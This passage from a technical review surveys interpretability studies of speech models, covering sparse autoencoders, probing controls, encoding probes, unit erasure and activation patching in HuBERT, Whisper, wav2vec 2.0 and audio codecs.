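If a weight $w(\tau)$ differs reliably from zero, the signal tends to rise or fall $\tau$ after the feature is active. The study tested 1,000 features from each model, using six minutes of audio to find each feature's strongest delay and the other nine to test it. After correction for the number of tests, about 15 of HuBERT's features (1.5%) and about 10 of Whisper's (1%) passed.

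The correction makes it unlikely that all of these passed by chance. But many are the vowel features mentioned earlier, and vowels are among the loudest parts of speech. The study reports no comparison with loudness alone, so some features may match the signal only because they follow loudness. Some correlations occurred at a delay of almost zero, before a brain could process the sound. Aparin and colleagues explain that both networks have access to later sound, so a feature for a word can become active at a different time than the listener's response to that word.

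### Other models, and the gap for wav2vec 2.0

Aparin and colleagues say that limited computing power kept them from studying wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM in detail. Other work covers WavLM but not wav2vec 2.0. In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, Mariotte and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 2,048 features on HuBERT, WavLM and two networks for music and general sound. They used ten hours of recordings of 20 singers and averaged each recording into a single vector, which removes nearly all information about individual speech sounds.

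A linear classifier identified singing techniques such as vibrato and trill with 73.0% accuracy from HuBERT's layer 3 and 59.8% from layer 12. Replacing the original vectors with sparse features hardly changed the accuracy unless very few features could be active. In the network for general sound, for instance, accuracy changed little when 95% of the features were zero and fell sharply only at 99%, when about 20 were still active.

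Mariotte and colleagues also predicted 88 standard voice measurements, such as pitch and formant frequencies, from the sparse features and from the original vectors. The sparse features predicted them no better, but needed fewer numbers for each measurement. They note that some concentration is expected, because fewer active features have to contain the same information. In HuBERT and WavLM, pitch was among the ten best-predicted measurements in early layers, and formants were among them in the last. This agrees with the order found by probes, but the rankings only compare measurements within a layer. Formants could enter the top ten because pitch became harder to predict, even if formants became no easier.

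Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, compared seven audio models and found large differences in how many sparse features held the evidence for a label, such as a type of sound. In a model trained on pairs of sounds and captions, about eight features held most of it. In speech models, the evidence was spread over more features, which had more mixed responses. This fits the difficulty of erasing "A". When they distorted the recordings, Whisper's overall vectors kept roughly the same direction, but the features the classifier relied on stopped activating. A feature that is reliable on clean audiobooks may therefore be useless on recordings made in a noisy room.

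No study seems to have trained sparse autoencoders on WaveNet itself. The closest work is *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, in which Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained them on MusicGen, a music generator that predicts a sequence of audio codes instead of samples. No study seems to have examined wav2vec 2.0 as closely as Aparin and colleagues examined HuBERT, either.

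Wav2vec 2.0 would be easy to add, because its smaller version has the same number of layers and units as the HuBERT model they used. If its top layers return towards the input, as the layer results described earlier suggest, features that match phonemes should be most common around layers 6 to 8 and rarer in layers 11 and 12. Running the test on masked frames as well would show whether the last two layers behave oddly here too.

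### Accent in audio codecs

Audio codecs have proved difficult for sparse autoencoders. Aparin and colleagues trained one on EnCodec but dropped it because the features weren't sparse enough. Paek and colleagues, who also used EnCodec, note that audio is denser than text and that today's programs describe audio features less reliably than language models describe text features.

*Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how four codecs encode a speaker's accent. EnCodec and DAC learned mainly to reproduce sound, while SpeechTokenizer and Mimi also learned to match representations from HuBERT and WavLM. Wang and colleagues averaged each recording into one vector and trained a classifier to distinguish American from British accents. They then retrained it on sparse features, using 16 combinations of dictionary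 size and sparsity, and measured the change in its F1 score.

They also split the features into two parts. If the sparse features of a recording are (0, 3, 0, 1, 0), the position version is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which keeps only which features are active. The magnitude version is (3, 1), which keeps only how strong they are, from largest to smallest. The table shows the results for the sparsest setting and the smallest dictionary, with the last three columns giving the change in percentage points:

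| Codec | F1 from original vector | All information in the features | Positions only | Magnitudes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (6 kilobits a second) | 80.2% | −17.3 | −39.1 | −19.6 |
| DAC | 79.7% | −5.6 | −9.8 | −5.0 |
| Mimi | 88.8% | −6.4 | −8.1 | −38.9 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 92.4% | −4.5 | −7.2 | −23.8 |

In Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, accent is encoded mostly in which features are active. For DAC and EnCodec, the magnitudes of the features usually gave better results than which features were active. Wang and colleagues had expected the two groups to differ, because accent depends more on phonetic detail than on general acoustic properties.

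The classifier probably learned nothing about accents from EnCodec's positions. Its score of 41.1% (80.2 minus 39.1) is the same as that of a classifier that always answers "American". American speakers make up 69.9% of the test recordings, so always giving that answer yields an F1 score of 82.3% for American and 0 for British, an average of 41.1%. Wang and colleagues found that EnCodec's activations were unevenly spread over the features, which fits with Aparin and colleagues' failure to get a sparse description of it. At 1.5 kilobits a second, where EnCodec has fewer codebooks, the loss with all the information in the features was only 7.3 points.

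Wang and colleagues measure interpretability by the change in F1, on which DAC did best in 13 of the 16 settings. But this score measures only how much information about accent survives in a sparse form. A codec could score perfectly even if a listener couldn't describe any of its features, and the researchers don't report what any feature responds to.

For DAC, a classifier given only a sorted list of feature strengths, with no information about which features were active, reached an F1 score of about 75%. The recordings come from 11 collections, and if British and American speakers tend to come from different ones, the classifier may have learned to recognise differences in microphones or background noise instead of accents. Repeating the test within a single collection that contains both accents would remove most of this uncertainty.

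## Whether the models use the information that probes find

A probe meant to detect accents may instead detect differences between microphones. Even when a probe detects the intended property, the network may never use the information the probe extracts.

Suppose a layer has two units, and everything after it depends only on their sum:

| Phone | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 (the probe) | Unit 1 + unit 2 (the network) |
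|---|---|---|---|---|
| [b] | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| [p] | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| [m] | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| [s] | 3 | 5 | −2 | 8 |

A probe that subtracts the value of unit 2 from that of unit 1 recognises voicing perfectly. The rest of the network receives only the sum of the two values, which separates sounds that block the air ([b] and [p]) from sounds that let it out ([m] and [s]). Adding (−2, 2) to the vector for [b] gives the vector for [p]. This changes the probe's answer but not the network's output, because the sum stays the same.

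Deleting a unit would mislead in the opposite direction. Setting unit 1 to zero lowers the sum for [b] from 4 to 1, which changes the output. A researcher who had noticed that unit 1 is higher for voiced sounds might then wrongly conclude that the network uses voicing.

### Controls for probes

The standard controls instead test how much of a probe's score comes from what the network learned. One control runs the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. The training study described earlier made a similar comparison, using a nearly random wav2vec 2.0, and found that phoneme scores depend mostly on training while relative-pitch scores don't.

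*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes two more controls from research on text. Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 also training the probe on a control task with random labels. For example, each word might get a label by coin toss and keep it wherever the word occurs. A probe that learns these labels almost as well as the real ones can memorise words, so its score on the real labels means little. This check would have been useful for the probe that seemed to detect dropped consonants, because that probe may have recognised the words. Shuffling the labels example by example is a weaker check, because a word then has no consistent label for the probe to memorise.

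The third control accounts for correlations between properties, such as a word's identity and its part of speech. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, also gives the probe the word's identity and measures what the representation adds. For the same purpose, Huo and Dunbar subtracted phoneme averages before looking for words.

The voicing probe in the table could pass all three controls, because they test where the information came from and not where it goes.

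### Reconstructing the representation from known properties

Shen and colleagues also reversed the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts a layer's activations from a list of known properties. Its score is the share of the variation that it fails to explain:

$$UV=\frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}.$$

Here $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total variation in the activations and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the variation that remains after the prediction. The researchers then leave out one property, fit the regression again, and take the increase in $UV$ as that property's contribution. If two properties overlap, leaving one out increases $UV$ only by the share of variation that the other can't predict.

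They applied this to about 230,000 non-silent frames of audiobook speech in three versions of the smaller wav2vec 2.0: the pre-trained network, one fine-tuned to recognise speech, and one fine-tuned to identify speakers. The properties were 25 acoustic measurements (such as pitch and loudness), the probability of each phone, the speaker's identity, grammatical features, and word vectors computed from text.

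For comparison, they trained ordinary linear probes on the same layers. The accuracies for the pre-trained network, averaged so that every speaker or phone counts equally, include these:

| Layer | Speaker identity | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.4% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| 9 | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| 11 | 64.3% | 43.3% |
| 12 | 94.5% | 46.3% |

In the encoding probe, acoustic and phonetic properties both contributed more than speaker identity to the pre-trained network's representations, which is evidence against concluding that the last layer mainly represents the speaker.

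The two results are compatible. Suppose one unit is 3 or −3 depending on the phone, another is 0.1 or −0.1 depending on the speaker, and neither has any noise. A probe can read both perfectly, but the speaker accounts for only 0.01 of a total variance of 9.01, or about 0.1%.

The contrast was sharpest in the network fine-tuned to identify speakers. From about layer 7 upwards, leaving out the phonetic or the acoustic properties barely changed the unexplained share, while leaving out the speaker's identity raised it to nearly 1. Ordinary probes could still identify phones from the top layers with accuracy well above chance.

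The encoding probe also tested whether wav2vec 2.0 represents grammar as well as words. Removing the grammatical features worsened the reconstruction even when the word vectors remained, so word identity doesn't explain all of the grammatical information. The effect was smaller than in the text model BERT.

The method puts different properties on one scale and separates those that occur together. But a property can explain more simply because its description is longer. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the contribution of words fell to 57% of its former value. It is therefore safer to compare one property across several networks than to rank different properties within one network.

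A large contribution also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. The next layer could multiply the small speaker unit in the example by 100 and the large one by zero. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they only observe the network with their probe and can't establish what role a property plays in its computations.

### Erasing units for male and female voices

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, looked for units that they could remove. They worked mainly with MelHuBERT, a version of HuBERT that takes mel spectrograms as input, and examined the small network that processes each frame after attention. It has 3,072 units in the middle, and its output is

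$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{3072} h_i v_i ,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $v_i$ is a learned vector that the unit adds to the result. Replacing $v_i$ with zeros erases the unit's effect.

They counted a unit as active in a frame if its absolute value was in the top 1%, which is about 31 units. To find units for women's voices, they listed, for each phone spoken by women, the units that were active in more than 1% of its frames, which is more often than chance. They kept a unit if it was listed for at least 80% of the phones, then dropped any that also qualified for men. The same procedure gave units for vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants, and for three ranges of pitch divided at about 129 and 180 Hz. Many of the gender and pitch units were the same, as expected given that men's and women's voices differ in average pitch.

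The erasure test used a MelHuBERT fine-tuned to identify speakers. The table shows the increase in its error rate, in percentage points:

| Units erased | Male speakers | Female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 22.43 | 2.24 |
| Female | 4.10 | 18.58 |

Each group is a control for the other, because general damage would have affected both about equally. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned network uses these units to tell speakers apart. It doesn't show that the network did so before fine-tuning, because training with speaker labels considerably changed the activation patterns and made the gender and pitch groups much more distinct.

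In the network trained without labels, Lin and colleagues removed about 80% of these units but kept the ones tied to phones, gender and pitch, then continued training on the original self-supervised task. This network did better at phone recognition, speaker identification and F0 reconstruction than one from which they had removed the units with the smallest weights. But the remaining units can take on new functions during the extra training, so the test shows that the protected units are worth keeping without showing what they did before.

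Most of the models examined had clear groups for gender and pitch, but wav2vec 2.0 scored particularly low on both. It may still encode these properties, spread over directions that don't align with any single unit.

### Replacing activations in speech recognisers

Erasing a unit can push a network into a state that no recording would produce. Activation patching instead replaces activations with ones from another run of the network. *Beyond Transcription*, a 2025 study, applied this method to Whisper and to Qwen2-Audio, which joins a Whisper encoder to a language model. Both learned from transcripts, so the results don't carry over directly to models trained without labels.

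For the first experiment, the researchers synthesised 700 sentences in which one word was unexpected but sounded like a likelier one, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would fit. Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. For these cases, the researchers ran the model on white noise, saved the activations $a_{\text{ref}}$ of one component, and mixed them into the run on the sentence:

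$$\tilde a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{orig}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{ref}} .$$

Patching restored the spoken word in 136 of Whisper's 153 errors and 176 of Qwen2-Audio's 251. Patching the encoder alone restored it in 130 of Whisper's errors and 171 of Qwen2-Audio's. *Beyond Transcription* concludes that the encoder contributes expectations about the context, which can override the sound. Researchers usually attribute such expectations to the decoder.

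The success rates probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The study patched many components and apparently counted an error as corrected if any of the patches worked. It also patched only sentences that the model had got wrong. When the model scores two words almost equally, any disturbance may change which one it outputs, and starting from an error makes every switch between the two look like a correction. Applying the same patches to the other 547 sentences would show how often they turn Whisper's correct answers into errors.

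In the second experiment, the researchers collected 102 recordings that tend to make Whisper repeat a phrase over and over. They replaced activations in the decoder with ones from clean recordings that caused no repetition, or set them to zero. The decoder takes in information from the encoder through cross-attention. Changing the cross-attention in layer 23 stopped 76% of the repetitions, and changing it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Changing just one of the 640 attention heads (the parallel averages in an attention layer) stopped 78.1%. Changing self-attention or feed-forward layers had no measurable effect, so the repetitions didn't stop simply because the decoder was disturbed.

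### Emotion that a model encodes but rarely uses

In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) compared what five speech language models encode about a speaker's emotion with what they answer. Four of the five take in sound through Whisper's encoder or a similar one. The models had to label recordings from two collections of acted speech as happy, sad, angry or neutral. They were right 47.4% of the time on average, while a linear probe on their activations at the moment of answering was right 75.2% of the time.

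Peng and Nuchged divided this gap into two main parts. A model computes a score for each of the four options and normally gives the answer with the highest score. If the scores contain the right information but favour one option too much, a better rule for reading them would help. Any information that the scores don't contain can't be recovered in this way. On one of the collections, CREMA-D, three of the models compare as follows:

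| Model | Answers given | Best linear rule on the four scores | Probe on all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Phi-4-MM | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

Qwen2-Audio loses the most information about emotion at the last step, where it turns scores into an answer. Phi-4-MM loses the most before that step, because its scores contain little of the information that the probe finds. Adjusting the scores so that a model no longer favoured one option improved the answers of all five models on both collections, by 1 to 14 percentage points.

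The scores are weighted sums of the activations, so a change at right angles to all four sets of weights leaves them exactly as they were. The difference between the two units in the voicing example has the same relation to their sum. In an earlier layer, however, such a direction could still affect the answer through the layers that follow. Peng and Nuchged tested this with pairs of recordings in which one speaker says the same words with different emotions. They changed the first recording's activations $h_r$ to

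$$\tilde h_r=h_r+P_S(h_d-h_r),$$

where $h_d$ comes from the second recording and $P_S$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen set of four directions.

Swapping the four directions aligned with the scores changed the answer 2 to 36 percentage points more often than swapping four random directions. Swapping four directions outside the scores, chosen because a probe could read emotion from them, changed the answer at most about 2 points more often than the random swap. So these models encode emotion in directions that have little influence on their answers. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that emotion could still affect the answer through a combination of more than four directions.

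*Represented but Ignored* reports that shifting a late layer's activations along the average difference between two emotions systematically changes the answer probabilities. That average difference can include directions aligned with the scores, and changing such directions also changed the answers in Peng and Nuchged's experiment, so the results need not conflict. Whether a model "uses" emotion therefore depends on which part of the emotional information a researcher changes.

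### What counts as an effect in wav2vec 2.0

All of these tests depend on an output that a person can read, which wav2vec 2.0 has only after fine-tuning. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) studied cases where an [n] sounds like [m] because of the next consonant. It swapped the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward layers in a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned to output letters, and measured how each swap changed the probabilities of "n" and "m". A researcher who edits the pre-trained network has no letter probabilities to compare, so they have to choose something else to measure.

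The most direct choice is the network's own training loss, which measures how well it distinguishes the true content of a hidden frame from distractors. Suppose the hidden frame is a [b], the only distractor is a [p], and the network's output has a similarity of 0.8 to the [b] and 0.6 to the [p]. With the scaling that Baevski and colleagues used, the loss is 0.13. If removing the voicing direction from the visible frames makes both similarities 0.7, the loss rises to 0.69. The loss in this example depends only on the difference between the two similarities, so an edit that lowers both by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

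A test would need to use the same masks and distractors with and without the edit, because training draws them at random, and to include a random edit of the same size for comparison. The clearest evidence that the model uses voicing would be more confusion between [b] and [p] but not between [b] and [m], which are both voiced.

*Don't stop the training* (2022) computes this loss on new sounds and uses it to update the network's weights after each sound. It then compares the activations with recordings from the auditory cortex of ferrets. Neither step tests whether the network uses a particular property.

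The second choice is to measure performance on a later task. Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, come close to a test on wav2vec 2.0's own task. They removed units in stages and continued training on the original objective after each stage, but judged the result by later tasks. They also tried removing about three quarters of the feed-forward units in one step, with these results:

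| wav2vec 2.0 | Speaker identification accuracy | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.2% | 5.7% |
| Units with the smallest weights removed | 63.4% | 11.2% |
| Units tied to sound and voice clusters protected | 70.7% | 11.3% |

Protecting the chosen units preserved much of the speaker information but did not help preserve phone information. When the researchers removed units in stages, protection raised speaker accuracy only from 57.4% to 58.3%, possibly because the repeated training let other units take over.

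Changes that have little to do with how the original network worked can also improve performance on a later task. *Interpreting A Pre-trained Model Is A Key For Model Architecture Optimization* (2021) found that some frames in wav2vec 2.0 always receive strong attention, whatever the other frames contain. Restricting attention in some layers to nearby frames improved speech recognition by up to 4.8 percentage points. Recognition evidently didn't need the original pattern of attention, but the network might still use it to fill in hidden speech.

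Cox and Barker (2026), in *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models*, use "intervention" in a different sense, to mean changing the input to a speech synthesiser. They had each of 32 synthetic voices say each of 256 sentences. They averaged the output of a frozen speech model's last layer over each recording, and trained a small network to split this average into two halves. The network was trained to make one half similar for recordings of the same sentence and the other half similar for recordings of the same voice.

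They tested both halves on real speech. The speaker scores in the table are error rates for deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker, where 50% is chance. The keyword scores are accuracies for recognising single words.

| Model | Speaker errors: original / speaker half / content half | Keyword accuracy: original / content half / speaker half |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 45.5% / 36.8% / 43.2% | 81.2% / 46.8% / 40.3% |
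| HuBERT | 36.4% / 27.2% / 42.6% | 95.7% / 89.7% / 85.1% |
| WavLM | 38.7% / 24.7% / 42.5% | 96.9% / 93.0% / 84.9% |

The speaker half made voices easier to compare in all three models. The separation was incomplete, since the speaker half of WavLM still allowed 84.9% accuracy on keywords. For wav2vec 2.0, the content half lost much of the information about words, perhaps because the method used the last layer, which other studies had also found to be a poor source of that information. These results show what a trained tool can extract, but not whether the speech models use such a division, because the models never process the two halves. However, pairs of recordings that differ only in the voice or only in the words are well suited to activation patching.

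The third choice is to use a vocoder to turn the edited activations back into sound, as in the experiments with a voicing direction in WavLM. The effect is then easy to hear, but it depends on how the vocoder learned to use the activations.

### WaveNet's next sample

With WaveNet, a researcher doesn't have to make this choice, because its output is a set of probabilities for the next sample. Both tests suggested earlier for Hua's pitch signal rely on this output. In one, the network generates sound while the edit is in place. Each generated sample becomes part of the input for the next, so a small effect could build up until it is audible, but a small error could also grow until the sound is no longer speech.

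The other test checks whether predictions get worse for vowels but not for [s], and it can use a real recording. The network then always predicts from correct past samples, so errors can't build up in its input. If the edit worsens the vowel predictions more than a random edit of the same size does, the network uses the pitch signal for the task it was trained on.
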